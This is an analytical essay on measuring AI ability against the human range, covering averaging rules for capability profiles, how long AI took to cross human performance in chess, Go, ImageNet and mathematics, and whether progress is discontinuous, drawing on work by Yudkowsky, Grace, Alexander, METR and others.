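When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and strengths fully make up for weaknesses. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, becomes the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score at very large negative values. GPT-5 scores 58% when *p* is 1, 16% when it is 0, and 0% when it is −1. Fourati's 58% is one point above the published total. He prefers to average over the range from −1 to 1, which gives 24%.

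The 16% depends on the number Fourati substitutes for GPT-5's zero for storing memories. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so he replaces that zero with a tiny number. Using 1% instead would have given about 39%. An exact zero on any ability makes the stricter averages hard to interpret.

Google DeepMind has offered both a single label for an AI system's overall ability and a full profile of its abilities. In 2023 its researchers proposed "Levels of AGI", which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) presents in a table. A system at the lowest AI level, "Emerging", matches or slightly outperforms an unskilled person on many kinds of non-physical tasks. ChatGPT and Google's Bard were the early examples. The next level, "Competent", starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and a system must reach that percentile on most tasks,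 according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

The first two levels therefore use different reference populations, and "Emerging" covers everything between them. "Unskilled" also means different things for different tasks. Someone unskilled at translating from Danish knows no Danish and scores zero, so almost any program passes. Hardly any adults are unskilled at recognizing a friend's face, so passing is much harder.

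The 2026 framework of Burnell and colleagues profiles a system with a separate percentile for each of ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. The baseline group is adults with at least upper secondary education. If a system falls below this group's median on even one faculty, Burnell and colleagues count that as a significant weakness and expect the system to struggle with some real tasks. They have published profiles only of hypothetical systems, not of real models.

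That standard is stricter than it sounds. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be only about 9%. The same arithmetic affects any rule based on the weakest ability. At the same correlation, about 40% of people would be in the lowest tenth on at least one faculty. It would be odd to say that 40% of people have not reached the low end of human ability, so a machine's weakest ability should be compared with people's weakest abilities.

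### One profile under several rules

A hypothetical system ranks at the 95th percentile of all adults for reading notices, the 90th for arithmetic, the 85th for judging polite behaviour, the 5th for understanding everyday scenes and the 1st for housework. In this example, "above the low end" means above the 10th percentile.

| Rule | Result | Above the low end? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 55 | yes |
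| Geometric mean | 21 | yes |
| Harmonic mean | 4 | no |
| Weakest ability | 1 | no |
| Full profile | 95, 90, 85, 5, 1 | on three abilities out of five |

The results of the first three rules are no longer strictly percentiles. To convert them back, we have to apply the same rule to people. If the five abilities were independent, the system's average would beat about 66% of people's averages, and its weakest ability would beat about 5% of people's weakest abilities. The system would still be well above the low end when judged by its average and below it when judged by its weakest ability.

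The average also depends on how someone drew up the list. Counting dishes and laundry as two abilities, both at the 1st percentile, lowers it from 55 to 46, even though the system hasn't changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their scale, where splitting one benchmark into two similar ones doubles its weight.

Which rule is right depends on how a job combines the abilities. A home help has to read the medicine label, notice that someone has fallen and wash up, so the weakest ability is the best guide, because one missing ability can rule a system out. An office that only wants its letters answered can ignore how well the system does housework. The average makes sense where strengths offset weaknesses, as in an exam with a single pass mark. The full profile is the safest choice for people who don't yet know what they will use the system for, because they can apply their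 own rule to it later.

### When a single scale is worth having

A single scale is still useful. The Rosetta Stone formula explains, on average, 81% of the variation in AI scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its capability estimates also correlate closely with the length of the software tasks that models can complete. A single scale can also cover many years of progress, whereas any one benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. A profile of 38 benchmarks would be much harder to follow over time, especially with four fifths of the scores missing.

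Romero and colleagues add that units of measurement are conventions. The metre was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and human ability could serve as a similar reference point. But lengths keep the same order in any unit, while the order of people and machines changes when eight benchmarks are removed, so the problem is not only the choice of unit.

Even among AI models, a single score doesn't capture every difference in ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better at coding than its overall capability score predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on a visual geography test. These differences are small enough that the scale is still useful for comparing models. The differences between people and machines are much larger, and are largest on tasks that nearly every adult can do. A single scale is therefore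 least reliable at the low end, where ranking might mean comparing a weak reader who can load a dishwasher with a model that can prove theorems but can't load a dishwasher.

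## How wide the human range is and how long AI takes to cross it

The best-known attempt to put people and machines on one scale is a line that Eliezer Yudkowsky used to draw in his lectures. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes two versions of it. The everyday version runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. In Yudkowsky's own version, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. The human range, meaning the distance between the weakest and the strongest human performance, is a very short stretch of his version.

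### The argument from similar brains

The full argument has three steps:

1. Human brains are nearly alike. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by some minor genetic tweaks.
2. The range of human intelligence is therefore narrow compared with the space below and above it.
3. AI should therefore cross that range quickly.

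The 2008 essay contains only the first two steps and is mostly about the space above Einstein. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he had reserved that part of the line for things like planet-sized computers. Yudkowsky argues that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers. On this view, Einstein did physics with a brain very poorly suited to it, and a machine built for physics could go much further.

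The essay doesn't specify how long AI will take to cross the human range. But in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted that AI would at some point far surpass everything else within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. In 2015, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote out the argument, including its third step, to reject it.

"Narrow" first describes the design of brains, then their performance, and finally the time it takes to develop a machine.

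Human brains are certainly similar to each other in design. But a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared parts would put the mouse close to Einstein too. To separate the mouse from Einstein, Yudkowsky needs a finer measure of how much two designs differ, and the essay doesn't give one.

How widely human performance varies depends on the task and the unit. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and the worst of a thousand people on abilities with natural units, such as running speed, and the best were often only two to three times as good. AI Impacts cites much larger ratios. In research laboratories of the 1950s, the top scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody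 scored 100. These scientists and students were all good enough to be in their field, so the ratios across the whole population are presumably larger.

Comparisons with animals are rarer. In a 1960s experiment on picking the odd object out of a set, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the quickest people 138. The gap between the monkeys and the children (710 trials) was about the same size as the gap between the children and the quickest people (622). As ratios, the gap among humans was much larger (5.5 against 1.9). This result fits poorly with a diagram that places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, although young children are a poor substitute for low-scoring adults.

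Only development time is a direct prediction about AI. It is also the easiest to check, because it needs just two dates.

### Why similar brains can perform very differently

Grace accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that this implies anything about the speed of AI progress. She compares them to a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, in which some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. The slow cars have a broken part, such as a fuel tank, which can be repaired in an afternoon because almost all the design work for a fast car is already there. A car built from scratch lacks that design, so matching the slowest car in the yard doesn't mean it will soon be fast. Its builder may need another two centuries.

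Her other example is a person who has just died. Their brain closely resembles a living one, and AI passed their level of ability long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that AI was about to overtake living people.

Grace also explains why people would differ in ability however hard it is to design a better brain. Each generation adds new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes old ones. The two processes balance when the average person carries a certain number of them. In a simple textbook model, if each person acquires *U* new harmful mutations and each mutation reduces the number of surviving children by a fraction *s*, then:

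$$\text{average number carried} = \frac{U}{s}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{U}{s}}$$

Suppose that *U* is 1 and *s* is 1%. The average person then carries 100 harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of 10. If each one costs 1.5 points on an intelligence test, the scores will have a standard deviation of 15 points. These numbers are invented, but the formula contains no term for the difficulty of engineering a cleverer brain. People would differ by this much whether the next improvement in AI took a week or a century. (Grace allows one exception: the harm done by a typical mutation might be closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.)

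Her reply is a strong objection to inferring a fast crossing from similar brains, but it doesn't support a slow one. If the spread of human ability has little to do with how hard it is to build a better machine, then the width of that spread is a poor guide to how fast AI will progress. To estimate the speed, we need cases in which AI has actually crossed the range.

### How long the crossing took

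For several tasks, AI Impacts has estimated the crossing time, which is the number of years AI takes to go from the bottom of the human range to the top. The last column gives the years from the first attempt to the low end of the human range, because Yudkowsky's claim is about that range relative to the space around it.

| Task | Reached the low end | Reached the top end | Crossing time | Time spent below |
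|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years | about 0 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years | under 19 years |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | about 5 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years | about 0 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | over 14 years |

Chess has the best measurements, because players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect this share of the points:

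$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

Beginners have a rating of around 800, and the highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. By the rating formula, a beginner would score about one point in 160,000 games against Carlsen. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that AI passed the top of this range in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902. The more famous date is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. The date when AI reached beginner level is less certain, because it comes from an unsourced chart in a 1999 book, and another unsourced chart has a machine above 1000 points in around 1950.

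Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006. From 2006 to 2020 the best program gained 656 points, or about 47 a year, so programs improved about as fast above the human range as inside it. At that pace, they took half a century to cross the 2,000 points of the human range. They spent almost no time below the beginners, since the first complete chess program seems to have been the one rated 800.

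The dates for Go come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Programs were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest, based on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and by October a newer version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. The crossing is much shorter if it is counted from the weakest professional instead of from beginners. No program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, so on that count the crossing took months or a year or two.

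AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when IBM's Arthur Samuel showed a program on television that could reportedly beat novices with ease. It dates the end to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before cancer forced him to withdraw. Chinook never beat him, so it was close to the best player but possibly still behind.

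The StarCraft figure is the weakest. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years, although its start and end dates are only 20 years apart. Its evidence for the start date is private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Its evidence for the end date is that DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who was only about 13th in that year's championship standings. The early programs also played the original StarCraft, while AlphaStar played its sequel, and the result depends on whether a program may issue commands faster than human hands can.

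ImageNet is the exception in the table. It is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the test taker gets five guesses at each photograph's category out of a thousand. For the low end of the human range, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five staff members and friends, who scored from 74% to 89% with a median of 81%. The top end is one annotator who had practised on several hundred pictures and got 94.9%. The best system of 2010 got 71.8%, just below the worst of the five. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet got 84.7%, and in 2015 another reached 95.5%. Six people are very few for a human range, but the speed at which AI crossed it doesn't depend much on which of the five we start from.

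The figures for games contradict Yudkowsky's diagram, while those for ImageNet fit it. Chess, draughts and StarCraft programs were within the human range for nearly all of the time they took to reach the top human level. Image classifiers spent at least 14 years below the human range and three years within it.

### Tasks missing from the list

Four of the five tasks in the table are games. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists one more crossing, in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and the rest of that list is games too. These tasks may not be representative, because AI researchers chose games for their clear rules and organised games have decades of human ratings. A task that AI crossed in a year would have left few data points to chart. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, adds backgammon, which took about two decades, but warns that board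 games are similar enough that they could all be exceptions. The fast crossings she knew of were in easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic.

The list also leaves out unfinished crossings, which makes crossings look faster than they are. It can't include a hundred-year crossing, because computers haven't existed that long. In an early version of its argument, AI Impacts placed robots in the fumbling and slow part of the human range for some manual tasks. In November 2026 leading models could still hardly load a simulated dishwasher. If AI ever finishes crossing the human range on such tasks, the crossing will probably be one of the long ones.

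Grace gives a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. At that rate, gaining 2,082 points takes 35 to 70 doublings, and 35 doublings at one every 18 months take 52 years, close to the 49 observed. Programmers also improved the software, so the match is partly luck. For human brains, she makes a very rough estimate of 300 points per doubling. Human brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about a third with intelligence, so those seven correspond to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. One published guess puts that at 300 points in chess, though she calls every one of these correlations problematic. A machine that improved at this rate would need only seven doublings,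 or about ten years.

The newest cases are much faster than any in the table. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, the best model went from near the bottom of the human range to ahead of the median player on almost every level in about six months of 2026, though nobody has shown that it matched the very best players. So although hand-built programs for classic games typically took decades to cross the human range, that doesn't predict how long a language model will take on another task.

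### Alexander's attempts at a reconciliation

Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing until he saw Grace's data. In his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he tries to explain how both could be right and finds a problem with each explanation.

He begins with Grace's point about harmful mutations. He thinks they can account for the differences between people, but that the original puzzle remains. Whatever the causes, the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein.

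Brains may be badly equipped for chess. Alexander compares the player to a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a few operations a second on a machine capable of billions. In the same way, people who are bad at chess would be running a slow imitation of a chess computer, while masters would have found a way to use more of the brain's real power. A mouse couldn't run the imitation at all. If so, the human range should be narrow on tasks that brains evolved for. Driving is a problem for this explanation, because it consists of recognizing objects and moving around them, which brains evolved to do. Yet Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and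 the best.

Uneven abilities may also explain why some machines seem to perform at a human level. A self-driving car had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but it coped badly with ice or with animals on the road. Such a machine's average could fall within the human range even if it did nothing at a human level. Alexander is sure that this happens, but he is surprised that abilities far above and far below human level would average out within the human range so often. Part of the answer may be that researchers and journalists pay attention to tasks where people and machines are close, rather than tasks where machines are far ahead, such as spreadsheet calculations.

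His favorite explanation is that the human range really is enormous. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI starts at zero and gains four points a year, it reaches the chimpanzee after five years, the village idiot after twelve and a half, and Einstein after fifty. It spends three quarters of that time within the human range, much as in chess.

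He admits that this is hard to believe, and the biological evidence he finds is thin. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range is almost as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's (275 to 500). But brain volume is a weak guide to intelligence. On a measure that adjusts for body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Whether chimpanzees are closer to mice or to humans on this measure depends on whether you subtract the scores, which puts them closer to mice, or divide them, which puts them closer to humans.

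If the human range is huge, evolution produced it in a very short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. In 2017, AI didn't seem to work this way, since every better chess program had taken a lot of work. The language models that followed fit this pattern better, because much of their improvement came from more computing power and more text.

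### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 an X user wrote that the main lesson of the last few years was that the chart with the tiny gap had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism", but added that it was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in May and September 2024. He also said he had won a bet with his peers on the subject, probably one about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

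Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had conceded too much. They said the diagram was about how much room there is above Einstein, and that language models have no bearing on that. He rejected this defence, replying that he had been wrong about how long AI takes to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

Other replies defended the fast crossing by arguing that language models were a special case. On this account, a model that learns to imitate text reaches the level of ordinary people quickly, because the internet is full of text by ordinary people. It then slows down, because text by brilliant people is scarce and researchers have to find new methods for each further step. The slow climb would then be due to the training text, and a system that learned in some other way might still cross the human range quickly. The objection is that progress did not slow when the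 easy text ran out. The length of the software tasks that models can complete kept growing at least as fast after GPT-4 as before it.

A more radical reply is that the models had not reached the level of the village idiot, so the crossing Yudkowsky had in mind hadn't started. On this account, they have read so much that they can get by with mediocre intelligence, and their test scores mostly reflect what they know. A person who plays a thousand games of chess or Go improves far more than a program that plays a thousand. This is weaker evidence against the programs than it seems, because they can easily play against themselves and researchers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer games. The reply also makes the prediction very hard to test. If no score counts as evidence that a machine has reached the low end, nobody can say when the crossing began.

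One participant considered a few years short. He wrote that even if AI needed ten more years and two theoretical breakthroughs to get from the village idiot to Einstein, its progress would look to him like an almost vertical line. He has a point on the scale of AI's history, but people who took part in the older debates remembered a much stronger claim. Alexander had once illustrated a sudden takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started to build a ring around the sun.

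### From weak students to the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Volunteers and experts certified it as correct the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so the result is at or beyond the top of the human range, and we can use its date to measure how long AI took to get there.

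Alpöge's proof is a late endpoint, and there are earlier candidates. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that models solved five of the six problems at the Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, and that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. In July Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, but the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that checking many formulas is hard for people and easy for machines. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* dates OpenAI's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis to 6 October. Using that proof as the endpoint instead of Alpöge's would shorten the crossing by only six weeks.

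The starting date is less certain, so the table gives the number of years from each of four models that people have plausibly placed at or above the low end of human ability.

| Low end reached with | To the Olympiad (July 2025) | To the Erdős conjecture (May 2026) | To the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT (November 2022) | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
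| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| o1 (September 2024) | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

November 2022 is the best-supported starting date for mathematics itself, because GPT-3.5 was probably better than some of the 15-year-olds who took the OECD's mathematics test but worse than most. An earlier model may also have been better than a few students, so four years is a minimum for the crossing that ends with the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky's starting dates give between two and two and a half years. On the Rosetta Stone scale of technical benchmarks, AI went from the level of an average human to that of a domain expert in a similar time, between December 2022 and May 2025.

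Four years is far longer than the weeks or hours suggested in 2008, but it is only about 5% of AI's history and less than a seventh of the time that Go or chess took. AI crossed the human range in mathematics quickly compared with the time it took to reach it, as Yudkowsky's diagram suggests, but slowly enough for several generations of models to fall within it. The last part went faster than specialists expected. Some forecasters had thought the hypothesis would remain unsolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. A month before the proof, Terence Tao, perhaps the world's leading mathematician, had suggested that people and AI together might solve it by 2050.

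The endpoint is less clear-cut because Alpöge worked with Claude. He steered the approach, and he says Claude outpaced him near the end. The date therefore marks what a very good mathematician and a model did together, whereas GPT-3.5 took its school test alone. If Claude had worked without him, AI might have taken longer to cross the human range, though the other results of 2026 suggest that the difference would be small.

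None of this shows when AI crosses the human range in everyday tasks, and the low end of that range differs from task to task. According to the OECD's expert ratings, AI could already answer in 2016 the reading questions that weak readers struggle with. At laundry, it has not yet reached the low end. A crossing has to be measured within one subject, so the ten years from reading in 2016 to the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 don't count as one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that excelling at one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability beyond it.

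Mathematics and home help also require different levels of reliability. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries could be better at mathematics than anyone alive, because a proof only has to work once and a checker can harmlessly discard the failed attempts. The same model could still be useless in a home, where it has to get the medicine right every morning and can't undo a dropped plate.

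The human range is also much wider on some tasks than on others. In mathematics it stretches from people who can't work out a percentage to people who win the Fields Medal, but most adults can load a dishwasher or find the way through a simple maze nearly as well as anyone. On tasks with such a narrow range, a machine could spend decades below it and then cross it in months, as the leading models, with help from Python, seem to have done on BabyVision's visual test between January and July 2026. Robots may cross the range for loading a dishwasher just as quickly once they can hold a plate, but the four years that AI took in mathematics don't help predict when that will happen.

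## What would make the arrival a discontinuity

AI took about four years to cross the human range in mathematics. That is fast, but it doesn't show whether its ability jumped at any point, because a quantity can rise very fast without a jump.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress:

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{step}}{\text{earlier progress per year}}$$

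A step of 30 points equals 15 years of progress on a trend of 2 points a year, but only two years on a trend of 15 points a year, where it would attract much less attention. Measured in years of progress, chess programs made a jump of slightly over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified only about five such jumps.

AI Impacts treats quantities that start from zero separately, because the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand. New benchmarks have a similar problem. The record on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026. Models had gained about seven points in the four months between the test's release and that jump, so the jump equals roughly a year of progress at that pace, but four months is too short to establish a trend.

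A jump is also easy to confuse with two other patterns. The three invented histories below all start at 20 points and end at about 58.

| Year | Jump | Change of rate | Steady growth of 24% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 25 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| 3 | 54 | 35 | 38 |
| 4 | 56 | 46 | 47 |
| 5 | 58 | 57 | 58 |

In the first history, the score jumps 30 points in year 3 and then goes back to gaining 2 points a year. In the second, the pace rises to 11 points a year and stays there. In the third, the growth rate is constant, so the yearly gains keep increasing. Someone looking at the second history in year 3 could easily mistake it for a jump, since 11 points equal five and a half years of earlier progress. The change of pace becomes clear only in the following years.

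Writers define "discontinuity" differently. The LessWrong post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* includes sudden changes in either the level or the rate of progress, and contrasts both with growth that is fast but continuous. AI Impacts' definition concerns the level, which is more useful for asking whether AI arrived at the low end of human ability all at once.

Dividing by the earlier rate removes the units but does not make the scale reliable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measuring the size of a leap requires an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount, as with degrees Celsius. There is no such scale for AI ability. Benchmarks usually rank models correctly, but a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

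### Smooth progress that looks like a jump

Percentiles can turn steady progress into an apparent jump. Suppose people average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 15, and a machine gains exactly 10 points a year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's score | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Percentile | 0.4 | 2 | 9 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 91 |

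The machine rises by about 8 percentiles a year for the first three years and by 25 in the fourth. By AI Impacts' formula, the fourth year brings three years of progress at once, even though the machine's score rises at a constant pace. Its percentile rises faster in the fourth year because most people score near the average, where each extra point moves the machine past more of them.

The machine therefore passes the lowest tenth of people slowly, then overtakes half the population in two years. The overtaking is faster when people's scores are closer together. If the standard deviation were 3 points instead of 15, the same machine would be below almost everyone in year 3 and above almost everyone in year 5. A robot's percentile at loading a dishwasher may well rise quickly in this way even if its skill improves slowly.

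Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. An errand that takes 20 correct steps succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{20}$$

if each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody corrects a mistake. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right finishes 12% of its errands. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Nine more correct steps in every hundred turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. Real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and go back, which makes the rise less steep.

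The timing of releases can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month, but the company releases a new model only once a year. The public sees no improvement for eleven months and then a jump of 12 points, which is one year of progress. Someone who tried a chatbot and came back three years later would see a jump of 36 points.

Surprise is poor evidence of a jump, even when experts are surprised. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR revisits forecasts for 2026 that she made on 14 January. By early March, the ones about software engineering already seemed much too conservative to her. Forecasters can make that mistake even when progress is smooth, if they underestimate how fast it is.

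### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers argued at length about whether abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did little better than guessing while larger ones did well. They called such abilities emergent. The worry was that testing existing models would not reveal what the next, larger one could do.

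Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. In one of their examples, a smaller version of the 20-step errand, a model had to add two four-digit numbers and got credit only if the whole answer was right. When they instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size.

One can accept this and still think the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Someone who relies on a machine to pay bills has no use for partial credit, because one wrong digit makes the payment wrong. For that person, the sudden improvement is real. Partial credit is more useful to a forecaster, because it shows improvement while the all-or-nothing score is still close to zero.

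Later work suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

### Rising tides and crashing waves

These disputes were mostly about benchmarks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led study, examines the same question for ordinary work. In a "crashing wave", models go quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually on both short and long tasks.

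The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of tasks in each occupation and kept those for which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of such work then rated the more than 60,000 answers by how a manager would view them. They judged that 60% were good enough to use without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

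To tell a tide from a wave, Mertens and colleagues measured how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person *T* minutes, their fitted curve is:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} T$$

The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The curve gives a success rate of about 68% for a ten-minute task and 57% for a ten-hour one. The slope is shallow and was nearly the same for the models of 2023–2024 (−0.27) as for those of 2025 (−0.28). Newer models improved by a similar amount on short and long tasks. The leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

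For the software and research tasks that METR uses, Mertens and colleagues calculated a slope of −1.08. If a model succeeds at 60% of such tasks, making them ten times longer lowers its success rate to about 34%, compared with 53% for ordinary work. METR's very short tasks don't explain the difference, since leaving them out only changed the slope to −0.99. Errors in the reported task times would have to be implausibly large to explain it. The researchers think the most likely reason is the kind of work. METR's tasks have definite right answers, and a single bug can make a program fail, while a manager will accept a letter with a clumsy sentence.

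OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports that explanation. In October 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That is a drop of 11 percentage points when task length doubles, whereas the slope that Mertens and colleagues found for ordinary work would imply a drop of about two.

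The survey is good evidence against a sudden jump in AI's ability across office work as a whole, but weaker evidence about any single task. If AI went from always failing to always succeeding at each of a thousand tasks, but on a different day for each, the average would rise smoothly even though every worker would see a jump in their own task. Each example in the survey went to only five models, so the data can't easily show how success on one example changed from model to model.

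METR's data suggest that such all-or-nothing tasks are common. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The survey also left out much of everyday life. Every task had to fit into a written prompt, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. They didn't have to open files, ask anyone a question or notice that a child needed picking up.

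### METR's time horizons

METR measures the ability of AI models in human working time. It pays people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the same form as the one above. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success. A two-hour horizon means the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take these people two hours, however long the model needs.

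In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks.

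Even this pace doesn't make AI jump from failure to success on tasks of a given length. Going from 10% to 90% success takes a gain of 4.4 in log-odds, so the time it takes depends on how much log-odds models gain each year:

| Tasks | Log-odds gained per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based work (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.36 | about 12 |
| METR's tasks | 1.1 | about 4 |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2 to 2.4 |

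The figure for METR's tasks is rough. It combines the slope of −1.08, which Mertens and colleagues estimated from older models, with the growth METR measured in November. If the slope for a single model were twice as steep, the rise would take two years. The last row uses the rise in OpenAI's success rates from March to October 2026, from 23% to 46% on the shorter tasks and from 13% to 35% on the longer ones. Two years is very little time for people who do such tasks for a living, but it is long enough for several generations of models to come out.

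None of this shows where the low end of human ability is. METR's human baseline comes from professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. An adult who has never programmed would fail almost every task. Witkin also objects, in *Against the METR graph*, that the sample of people is very small and biased.

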